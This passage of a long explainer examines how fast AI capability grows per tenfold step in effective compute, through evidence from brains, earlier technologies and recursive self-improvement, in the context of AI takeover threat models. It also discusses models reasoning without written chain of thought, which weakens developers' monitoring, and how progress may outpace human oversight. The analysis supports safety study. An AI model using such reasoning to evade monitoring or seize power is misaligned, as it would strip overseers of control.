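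A second leap is in what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, working this way, Astra can complete tasks that take a human roughly 15 to 40 minutes about half the time. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this figure could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Because Astra had nearly exhausted their tasks, they allow for anything from 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes would be ahead of the forecast. This matters for safety because developers watch for trouble partly by reading a model's written reasoning.

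The third case is UK AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, which has 32 steps. If the steps are independent, increasing a model's success rate on each step from 90 to 99 percent raises its chance of completing the attack from about 3 to 72 percent.

These jumps are consistent with the smooth index, because an average over 41 benchmarks moves little when one of them jumps. The formula also allows jumps on individual tests. With a steepness of 0.3, a 12-point gain on the index raises a model's score from 0.5 to 14 percent on a test that is far too hard for it, and the next 12 points raise it from 14 to 86 percent. Researchers add to the effect by writing new tests around whatever current models can't do, so scores begin near zero, and developers then have a published target to work on. Leaps on new tests are therefore partly a product of how people make tests, but models do gain real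 abilities, such as playing an unfamiliar game or breaking into a network.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

A proper test of the premise at the frontier would compare two leading models that differ only in size, but no company has published such a comparison for its strongest systems. A new model usually comes with more training compute, more reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better tools all at once, and OpenAI and Anthropic say little about how much each contributed. In a typical case, OpenAI launched Astra on the same day that it updated the software the model uses to operate a computer, and it reports a 1.9-fold increase in speed for the two changes together.

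Models released under the same name can differ widely in capability. Epoch AI's table gives GPT-5.5 Pro 162 points, GPT-5.5 159 and GPT-5.5 Instant 144, although OpenAI released all three within two weeks in the spring of 2026. The 18-point spread is larger than the best estimate for a tenfold step, and it could come from differences in size, training, thinking time or any mixture of these.

The mix of larger models, longer thinking and better harnesses matters for the argument about takeover because these become available at very different speeds. A developer needs months and a great deal of hardware to train a model ten times larger, which gives everyone else some time to respond. Anyone with spare chips can let a model think for longer immediately, and a better harness is software that its owner can install on every running copy in a day.

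## Evidence from brains, human ability and earlier technologies

The record of released models covers only a few years and one broad family of designs. Brains have a much longer record and provide the strongest case that a modest increase in size can matter enormously.

### Chimpanzees and humans

A human brain is roughly three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Humans have built nuclear weapons and gone to the Moon, and chimpanzees' survival now depends on humans leaving them room. Training a language model with three times the parameters on three times the text takes nine times the compute. If size alone accounted for the difference in what the two species can do, a single tenfold increase in training compute might separate a harmless system from one that could take over the planet.

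The blogger Scott Alexander sets out Yudkowsky's version of this argument in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase changed rather little, but the second brought language, mathematics and eventually spaceships. Someone extrapolating from monkeys to chimpanzees would have predicted that humans would be only slightly cleverer than chimpanzees. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Yudkowsky thinks developers might repeat that increase several times and get only ordinary improvements, until one more increase produces a system able to conquer the world.

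In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), however, Yudkowsky writes that the size ratio "tells us very little" because most of the difference almost certainly lies in the brain's algorithms. Natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an ape-like relative of early humans, into *Homo sapiens*, the change would probably have taken much less time.

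Yudkowsky does infer that large gains in intelligence don't always need exponentially more hardware, since the brain grew only about fourfold over some five million years. This could still fit Barak's formula, in which each equal gain in capability takes ten times the compute. Barak counts better algorithms towards the growth in compute, so the redesign that Yudkowsky credits could be worth several tenfold steps in effective compute. Nobody knows how to measure how much the redesign was worth, so the comparison can't determine the slope of Barak's line.

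Yudkowsky also argues from the energy demands of the human brain, which uses about 20 percent of the body's supply. When a mutation made the brain more efficient, natural selection could have favoured a smaller brain that did the same work. Human brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms increased the benefit of extra brain tissue. If the same holds for AI, today's measurements of the gain from a tenfold increase in size could understate the gain after a breakthrough in methods. He concedes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, so the benefit seems to have levelled off eventually, at least for survival and reproduction.

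### What natural selection favoured

The best-known reply, *Takeoff speeds* by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds a full one. The jump from chimpanzees to humans looks like an exception, because nothing of intermediate usefulness seems to have come between them. Christiano argues that natural selection wasn't favouring chimpanzees that were good at technology, science or passing on culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at all of these, but would have done little to help them survive. AI developers, by contrast, work directly on making their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily.

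Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Once it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. A company that cared about profit wouldn't have gone years without one. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo calls Christiano's reply the "changing selection pressures argument" and regrets that such an influential argument has received so little engagement.

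Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they aren't general. Natural selection favoured people who could chip flint axes and outwit one another, and the same brains could also design nuclear plants. He granted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, but he saw no reason to be confident that they will first build an AI with most of the depth and breadth of human intelligence and a fraction of its practical impact.

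Alexander thought Christiano had shown that the analogy deserves little weight, but a narrower worry remains. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* points out that simple improvements to chimpanzees evidently existed, since humans evolved, and that the question is whether AI developers would miss similar ones. Developers do sometimes miss them for a while. For example, no company released a reasoning model until September 2024, although the method then sped up progress sharply. Even so, the gain from the first reasoning models was far smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

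Christiano's reply also covers only the abilities that developers work on. He says that features of a technology can change rapidly when nobody is optimising them. AI companies train models to be useful, and presumably none trains a model to seize power. The ability to seize power would draw on many of the skills that make a model useful, such as programming and planning, so it should partly follow the general trend. But his argument gives less reason to expect a smooth rise in that ability than in usefulness.

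### How much of human power is culture

Human power also depends on things outside any one brain. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can tell each other what they have learned. Yudkowsky sets out this objection to his own argument at length. Crediting more of the Moon landing to language, writing and a large population leaves less to credit to better brains. And if learning to accumulate knowledge is a one-time gain for a species, an AI that starts with that ability can't repeat the gain by growing larger.

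The dates fit this account. Yudkowsky quotes a timeline by the economist Robin Hanson in which humans appeared about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Brains changed little between farming and industry, yet people's power over the world grew enormously.

Yudkowsky replies that culture needs the right kind of brain. Even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly between brains, they would probably never understand linear algebra. He also doubts that humans are far past the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it, whereas AI systems could copy complete skills, like thousands of Einsteins who could read each other's minds. He allows that a little sharing might bring most of the benefit of perfect sharing, but says the printing press seems to have brought civilisation larger returns than speech or writing had.

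The cultural explanation greatly weakens the claim that a somewhat larger brain makes its owner dominant, but it is less reassuring about AI. A language model takes in much of humanity's written culture during training, so it wouldn't need thousands of years to accumulate its own. And if human power comes mainly from many minds pooling what they know, the number of AI copies that can work together may matter more than the size of each model.

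### How wide the human range is

Comparing people tests smaller differences in brain size than comparing species does. People differ greatly in ability, but *Scaling laws vs individual differences* notes that their brain volumes vary less than twofold, from which scaling laws would predict very little difference in ability. Yudkowsky's example is John von Neumann, who was far more productive than the average scientist, evidently without a brain even twice the average size.

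In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to express gains from scale in terms of the range of human ability. He asks what further progress would bring once AI can do all AI research without people. He estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute would add about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession and also allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast. He warns of "huge error bars".

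A person who starts at the median of a profession and improves by one standard deviation reaches the 84th percentile. The table applies the estimate to a profession of two million people whose abilities follow a normal distribution. It starts from the median for illustration, although Greenblatt intends the estimate for systems already near the top.

| Tenfold steps in effective compute | Standard deviations above the median | Rank among 2 million people |
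|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000th |
| 1 | 1.2 | 230,000th |
| 2 | 2.4 | 16,000th |
| 3 | 3.6 | 320th |
| 4 | 4.8 | 1st or 2nd |
| 5 | 6.0 | best person in about 500 such professions |

In the lower half of the table, a single step takes the AI from having hundreds of human equals to having almost none. Greenblatt suspects a slower rule, in which each step improves the rank about twentyfold, may fit better among the very best people. Under that rule, the 320th-best system would become the 16th-best. He thinks this rule is too slow above the human range, because in Go the best program anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

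His evidence begins with exams taken by both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He converted each model's percentile into standard deviations from the human average and calculated the difference. GPT-4 gained 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 on GRE math, 1.4 on GRE verbal, 1.2 on the law-school admission test and 1.9 in AP Calculus. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute, so the gain is about one standard deviation per tenfold increase in effective compute. If Barak's hundredfold estimate is right, the gain is closer to 0.6. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 also each improved by about one standard deviation in programming contests and on a mathematics competition. Greenblatt thinks each had roughly ten times the effective compute for reinforcement learning of the one before.

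A comparison with brains gives a higher figure. Among people, a brain 12 percent larger goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Twenty increases of 12 percent make a brain about ten times as large, so a tenfold increase would add

20 × 0.3 = 6 standard deviations.

If a brain ten times larger corresponds to a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text, compute rises a hundredfold, and the gain per tenfold increase in compute falls to 3. Greenblatt gives this comparison little weight, though it raises his estimate somewhat. Age and harmful mutations may both shrink a brain and impair it in other ways, so the correlation may overstate how much size contributes. The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the observed variation.

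The same correlation supports Yudkowsky's view that size isn't the main difference between human and chimpanzee brains. Ten increases of 12 percent make a brain about three times as large, which would add about 3 standard deviations, or 45 IQ points. Most people with an IQ 45 points below average can still hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can do, so something besides size must account for much of the gap.

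### Small differences among great scientists

A small advantage in ability may bring a much larger advantage in results. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* gives Albert Einstein as an example. In 1905, while working full time in the Swiss patent office, he proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a fluid) and published special relativity. He hadn't needed three times the training of an ordinary physics professor. The post concludes that AI's achievements may rise steeply as it reaches the level of the greatest scientists, even if it isn't improving itself.

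The post attributes Einstein's success partly to his ability to follow very complex arguments without making a mistake. If that is right, some of his lead came from making slightly fewer errors at each step, which allows much longer arguments.

Readers of the post raised several objections. A scientist slightly ahead of all the others makes a disproportionate share of the discoveries, so that share is weak evidence of how far ahead he is in absolute terms. There was also little natural selection for skill in abstract physics, so a few people may be far better at it because of small genetic differences. Developers already train AI for abstract reasoning, which makes a similar surprise less likely. One reader added that neither Einstein nor von Neumann seemed superhuman at making money or changing politics, though they may not have tried.

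The observation about money and politics is the most relevant to takeover, because someone seeking power has to overcome opponents, whereas a physicist looking for the right answer doesn't. Greenblatt thinks the best researchers at an AI company achieve much more than the median one, so high ability makes a large difference in that work. He is unsure how far this continues beyond the human range and thinks the returns to ability could diminish sharply soon after it.

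### From amateur to champion

Chess programs took about thirty years to cross the range of human ability from amateur to world champion, while computers became many thousands of times faster. Mac Hack VI played like an amateur when it entered tournaments in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Go was harder for computers. The best programs had reached only strong amateur level when Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to Greenblatt's reading of a published chart, one version of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, was rated about 2,400 after 15 hours of training, roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player. After 40 hours its rating was about 4,000, somewhat above the best human's.

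That is a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the compute, or more than 4 per tenfold increase. Greenblatt lowers the figure to between 2 and 4, because comparing two moments in one run can make progress look too fast. The final version used a larger network and apparently needed more compute to pass the same ratings. He adds that the returns might be closer to 1 if the program couldn't search ahead during play. The single run gained more than seven times as many Elo points per tenfold increase in compute as Jones's separately trained Hex players, which shows how much the method of comparison matters.

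The chess record includes the years people spent inventing methods and waiting for faster computers. The Go run shows how quickly a program can cross the range of human ability once its developers have a good method and enough hardware. Someone outside DeepMind who saw only finished programs would not have seen those 25 hours. So both the spacing of released systems and the smoothness of the training curve matter for takeover.

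### Jumps in earlier technologies

In the takeoff debate, Yudkowsky prefers precedents such as AlphaGo, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Bitcoin, which he thinks had no slightly worse versions before them. Christiano prefers chess engines, ships, computers and the Industrial Revolution, where progress was gradual. Alexander accepts that AlphaGo was a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs, but warns that anyone can reach any conclusion by picking the right comparison.

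A systematic search is more informative than a list of favourites. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls an advance discontinuous if it pushes a measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have predicted. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, expresses the size of a jump in years:

size of jump = improvement ÷ yearly progress before it.

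One series of chess ratings jumped in 2007 by the equivalent of a little over five years of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers use judgement to extend each past trend, so two people could estimate different sizes for the same jump.

AI Impacts concluded that jumps of more than about ten years' progress are rare on measures that people naturally care about. Early in its search, it had verified around five such jumps and knew of several other likely cases. What this count implies about their rarity depends on how many trends the researchers examined and how they chose those trends. The researchers found no convincing reason to expect AGI to be an exception, though they considered the question open.

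AI Impacts also answers the argument from brain size. If extra hardware brought disproportionately large gains, developers would presumably have bought a lot of it before reaching AGI, leaving little of the gain to arrive suddenly. This is persuasive when developers can see that scaling works and can pay for it. It is less persuasive if a new method suddenly makes existing hardware much more valuable, and AI Impacts accepts that some other discontinuity could make such a gain possible.

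By this measure, the first reasoning models were a small jump, equal to about one year of earlier progress on Epoch AI's index. But a jump that wouldn't count as large in a history of technology could still be dangerous in a field that moves this fast. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a five-year jump like the one in chess would add 70 points, compared with the 41 points between the original GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

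AI Impacts leaves out measures that go from zero to a positive number, because every new invention produces one. For example, the first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, but it wasn't a major technological change. AI Impacts argues that if a new technology mattered greatly, some broader measure would jump as well, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The ability to overpower humanity has also been zero for every system so far. A broader measure, such as skill at breaking into networks, might show that systems were getting closer to that ability, but only if someone had chosen to track it.

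AlphaGo's jump could reflect a burst of spending rather than a leap in ideas. If a company puts far more money and hardware into a problem than anyone had before, progress will jump above the trend even if each dollar buys no more progress than it used to. AI Impacts raises a related doubt about AlphaZero, which some people consider a jump in playing several games with one system. It asks whether anyone had previously put effort into that goal, a question it had not investigated. If spending explains most of AlphaGo's jump, the jump is a weak precedent for AGI, because AI companies already spend heavily on general-purpose models. It is still a fair precedent for any particular skill that developers have neglected.

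### If AGI comes from a new design

Measurements of language models are informative about AGI only if AGI will resemble those models. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects that it won't. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple general method for figuring things out, and that someone will eventually build an AI around a similar method. Between them, billions of people with essentially the same brain design have learned every existing trade, and copies of one such AI could do the same. If he is right, trends across language models place no limit on how suddenly such an AI could improve.

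Byrnes guesses that getting from such a system's first impressive results to superintelligence would take as little as 0 to 30 person-years of research. He says *AI 2027* puts the figure at millions of person-years. He compares today's language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which were useful within their limits until a different kind of program overtook them.

Critics reply that the new design would have crude versions too, which would need huge amounts of hardware and which developers would probably combine with language models. They add that natural selection works through small changes that each bring some benefit, so the brain's method is unlikely to be all or nothing. One answer is that someone copying a steam engine part by part may find that nothing moves until the last part is in place, even though engineers developed the engine in small steps.

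The comparison with Go also partly weakens Byrnes's argument. The programs before AlphaGo already played at a strong amateur level, so by analogy language models would already be doing a substantial share of human work when the new design arrived. But they could resist the new system only if they were close enough to it in ability, and Byrnes expects them to be far behind.

Barak answers the general form of this objection in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He concedes that superintelligence might need completely different approaches, but argues that people should then expect it later and regard the development of current models as less risky. This is a reasonable defence of continuing to scale up language models. It is less reassuring about the first AGI, because a later arrival doesn't make the jump any smaller. Developers could use the data centres built for language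 models to scale up a new design quickly, and better language models might help them find it sooner.

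## How quickly one tenfold step could follow another

The argument from modest steps holds only if people have time to respond to each step before the next one. How long a step takes depends on how fast effective compute grows, and AI that does AI research could greatly speed up that growth.

### Months per step

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a tenfold step takes

months per step = 12 / log10(g).

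At the estimated growth of 15 to 30 times a year, a tenfold step takes about eight to ten months. Barak estimated in a 2023 essay that each step would take five to ten years, but he assumed a fixed budget. Companies have raised their spending every year, so the steps have come roughly 6 to 15 times as fast as he estimated.

The growth rate of training compute is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put it at about 4.5 times a year since 2010. But the 90 percent interval they cite for 2022 to 2024 is wide, from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year, because most figures for the largest models are informal estimates. Across that range, if algorithms also become three to six times more efficient each year, a tenfold step could take 6.5 to 18 months.

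If everything behind this growth ran ten times faster, a tenfold step would take about a month. But AI researchers would mainly speed up the search for better algorithms, while chips would still have to come from factories. The table therefore treats algorithms and chips separately, starting from training compute that grows fivefold a year.

| Scenario | Months per step if algorithms now improve 3 times a year | Months per step if they now improve 6 times a year |
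|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Algorithms improve ten times as fast | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms improve ten times as fast, no growth in compute | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Algorithms and compute both grow ten times as fast | 1.0 | 0.8 |

New chips hardly affect the pace once algorithms improve that quickly. The dispute is over whether algorithms can reach that speed without many more chips.

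MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective compute grew about ten-million-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, including gains from better ways of using a model after its initial training. Those seven tenfold steps took about four years and brought language models from barely coherent text to fluent answers on almost any subject. At one step a month, a change of that size would take seven months.

The time needed to train a model doesn't necessarily help defenders. If a training run takes three months and methods improve tenfold every month, a run that starts three months after another has a thousand times its effective compute, and the public sees one large jump instead of three smaller ones. A developer in a hurry could also repeat the earlier run in nine days by using methods ten times as efficient.

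### When improvement feeds on itself

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research on algorithms and take a month to double the algorithms' efficiency. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work.

If the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, twice as many researchers finish the second in three-quarters of a month, and twice as many again finish the third in a little over half a month. Ten doublings, or about three tenfold steps, take less than four months. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, the first three take 1, 1.5 and 2.25 months, and ten take more than nine years. The break-even point is twice as much work, which keeps the pace at one doubling a month.

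*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that even complete automation of AI research leads to acceleration only if each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round requires. An "intelligence explosion" therefore might not follow once a machine can design better machines, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it unquestionably would. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever-growing research effort.

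Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next system) / rate at which progress gets harder.

If R is above 1, a small extra gain leads to larger ones in later rounds, and if R is below 1, its effects die away. A company may progress very fast with R below 1 by hiring more people or buying more chips, and a loop with R just above 1 may at first look like ordinary progress. A steep capability curve therefore can't show whether R is above or below 1.

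In Burtsev's model, the time a company takes to turn an improvement into a working successor also limits the speed. However fast the research goes, an extra gain can't grow by more than a factor of R in each development cycle. If R is 2 and the cycle takes six months, the gain can double at most once every six months. Cutting the cycle to one month raises the limit to one doubling a month.

Burtsev also expects the loop to weaken as a given approach nears its limits, so self-amplifying growth may last only until researchers have used up the improvements that approach offers. A new architecture could restart it. If companies learn from one another, the whole field can have an R above 1 even if no single company does. That would speed everyone up while helping rivals keep pace with one another.

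### Forecasts of the takeoff

The best-known model of this process is *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson ranks AI systems by the effective compute used to train them and asks how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. An AI counts as able to do a job if it is clever enough in principle, whether or not any employer uses it for that job. Scott Alexander summarises the report on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

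The result depends heavily on the size of that gap. Davidson puts it between one and nine tenfold steps, most likely about four. The upper end comes from an estimate that human-level AI might take 10^35 FLOP to train. The best models of the time took about 10^24 and also seemed well short of being able to do 20 percent of jobs. The lower end comes from human brains, which differ less than tenfold in size and neuron count between less able people who can do some jobs and more able people who can do others.

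In the model, impressive systems attract investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI takes over more and more of the research on algorithms and chips. Davidson expects AI to cross the gap of four tenfold steps in about three years. That is one step every nine months, no faster than the recent pace, partly because he expected effective compute to grow only about tenfold a year before AI did much of the research.

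He then expects AI to go from human level to far beyond it in 1 to 12 months. His main reason is that AGI would speed up software research more than tenfold, and that algorithmic efficiency already doubles about once a year. Ten doublings a year would be about three tenfold steps, or one every four months, from software alone.

A rough calculation by Davidson gives a faster start. If 20,000 researchers double software efficiency in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson supposes that a doubling will take a hundred times as much work by the time AGI arrives, or 4 million researcher-years. But a company with enough hardware to train an AGI could use a tenth of it to run about 100 million copies. Dividing the work among them gives a first doubling in two weeks, though Davidson allows about a month.

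The weak point is the assumption that 100 million copies can work in parallel. A few thousand might do everything possible before the next experiment finishes, and the rest would have to wait. Alexander tried different settings in an online version of the model and found it hard to remove the acceleration without making extra researchers or AI labour nearly useless, which he thought didn't match real economies. But a preset labelled "conservative" also removed it, and he calls every number in the model an educated guess at best. Davidson also assumes that capability rises smoothly with effective compute, so he largely sets aside new designs that could make these calculations irrelevant.

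In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated about a 60 percent chance that software progress alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. At the recent pace, three years of progress is about four tenfold steps, so the first case would mean a step at least every three months.

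MacAskill and Moorhouse consider technology in general, not only AI. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and they calculate that the total amount of thinking AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI's total rivals humanity's, they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They accept that particle physics and drug development would speed up less than mathematics, because their experiments are slow or expensive. More thinking doesn't translate directly into more technology, so the 500-fold difference in growth rates is a weaker guide to the pace of invention than it seems.

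### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop with existing data. In their model, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of the research effort behind it. The calculation assumes that both have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. It bases the effect of algorithms on capability on the link between training compute and the ECI, which implies that each tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 index points. The condition holds if each point a model gains increases the amount of research done by at least 15 percent, but the size of that increase is the missing quantity.

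This means research effort has to rise about tenfold over a whole tenfold step. The authors estimate that the actual gain has been at most 9 percent per point, which compounds to less than fourfold over a step. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have reported working four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, but the authors think fourfold is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent per point.

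Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but other estimates they list could reverse it. In one, algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent estimate. But research effort may have grown much faster than threefold. OpenAI says the share of its research compute spent on running coding models grew a hundredfold in six months.

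The average can also hide a recent change. If engineers had become twice as fast over the first 12 index points and twice as fast again over the last 4, the average would still be 9 percent, but the figure for the last 4 points would be about 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Other company figures also support this but don't establish how strong the loop is. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude's research decisions with people's, and Mythos Preview's were better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the 2025 models. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents do about three days'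 work for each day worked by its human researchers, and *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) gives the exact figure as 3.1. Lines of code and days worked measure activity, and a company can double both without finding better algorithms any sooner.

METR found that Anthropic's capability ratings have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which is closer to a measure of results. At that pace, a tenfold step would take four to five months.

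A loop can produce an acceleration of that size without sustaining itself. If each gain leads to a further gain 60 percent as large, which leads to another 60 percent as large as that, the total is

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original gain.

The estimate of 9 percent, against a threshold of 15 percent, fits this case. With steady growth in staff and chips, progress would settle at two and a half times its pace without the loop. A loop at a little under half the threshold would produce METR's 1.9, if none of the earlier progress came from feedback.

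### Barak's line and Pachocki's jumps

Barak assumed in 2023 that self-improvement makes the capability line steeper but keeps it straight. By this arithmetic, the assumption holds if the loop stays below the threshold, its strength doesn't change, and the supply of people and chips keeps growing at a steady rate. The line can still be very steep, since at 90 percent of the threshold, progress would run ten times as fast as without the loop, and a step would take about a month. If the loop is getting stronger, as the evidence suggests, the line bends upward even before the loop reaches the threshold.

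Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the recent speed of progress to continue as AI takes over more of its own development. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the systems of the next few years will probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". He is comparing them with the jumps of the three years since mid-2023, when his team saw the first results that convinced them reasoning models would scale. Progress would depart from Barak's straight line only if the jumps grew larger, so he and Barak disagree less about the shape of progress than about whether each advance should be called modest.

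Pachocki bases his forecast on internal results that outsiders can't examine, and a company raising money benefits when people believe its next models will be much better. Yet he uses the forecast to argue for restraint, writing that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them, so a company could be unprepared for what a particular model can do even if average progress is steady.

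### Chips, experiments and power

The main reason to doubt a rapid series of steps is that AI research needs hardware as well as ideas. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If AI makes ideas easy to produce, researchers will have far more of them than they can test. Nobody knows how well extra thought can replace experiments, and a study that tried to measure this was inconclusive.

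Better algorithms may also depend on larger training runs. One group found that algorithms for training on text improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale but 2.5 a year at the scale of the leading models. If many new methods help only in larger runs, progress in algorithms will slow when growth in the supply of chips slows. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping at all until the developer gets more compute. They add that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs, and might look for other methods if the supply of chips were fixed. In Pachocki's experience, meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute, which fits the view that better algorithms depend on larger runs.

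AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training has two stages that cost the same and AI can improve only one, the total cost can fall by at most half. Some components also have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI progresses quickly until the parts of the work it can't improve slow it down.

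The supply of hardware sets a slower limit. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year, while the largest training runs have grown 4 to 5 times a year, so those runs can't keep taking a larger share of the stock forever. If their growth slowed to 3.3 times a year, a tenfold step in effective compute would take 9 to 12 months at the present pace of algorithmic progress. Chips also need power and sites, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Investors might run out of money before AI earns enough to pay for further scaling, although higher revenue could also pay for more chips and make scaling faster.

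These limits make an endless acceleration unlikely, but they don't rule out a short one. A burst of only three tenfold steps would still raise effective compute a thousandfold. Greenblatt estimates that this is enough to take a system from the middle of a large profession to near its top in ability.

A burst would probably also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and slower progress in messier work. Breaking into computer networks gives fairly quick feedback too, so it may be among the skills that improve fastest. Employment and economic growth could then look almost normal while a skill useful for seizing power improved several times faster than usual.

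### Predictable change can be too fast to manage

OpenAI's 2025 statement treats continuous progress as a reason to expect that people can learn from each system in turn. OpenAI also wrote that within a few years AI might begin to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025). The reply calls this forecast reasonable but says it contradicts any suggestion of slow and gradual change. It also argues that "predictability alone doesn't make the situation safer", because an accurate forecast can describe a situation nobody could manage.

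MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Cuban Missile Crisis to illustrate what happens when technology speeds up and human deliberation doesn't. At ten times the historical pace, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed they would have taken a much riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours.

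Many institutions can't simply work faster. The US Food and Drug Administration has to give at least 15 days' notice before its advisory committees meet, and its meeting on the first Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. A delay like that matters little if steps come eight months apart, but if they come one month apart, a committee working at that pace would be discussing an AI system that its developer had already replaced.

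The best answer to this worry is that defenders would have faster AI too. Pachocki thinks the need for defensive systems is the strongest argument for continuing to train more capable models quickly, because AI could secure infrastructure and respond to hostile agents in real time. He also wants increasingly automated research to produce better methods of alignment and monitoring. MIRI objects that a system able to solve alignment might already be able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels of capability are. The faster the steps come, the less time a developer has to discover whether it has passed one level before the other. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain progress, but this can slow a company down only if the company is willing to wait until it has that confidence.

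## Whether a small lead would be enough to overpower everyone else

An AI system can take over only if it is stronger than everyone who resists, no matter how quickly it gains ability, and those resisting would have AI too. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak concludes that no absolute level of intelligence is catastrophic in itself, because the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to others.

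His example is North Korea. By common estimates it has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and probably chemical and biological weapons too. A state with that arsenal might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per capita.

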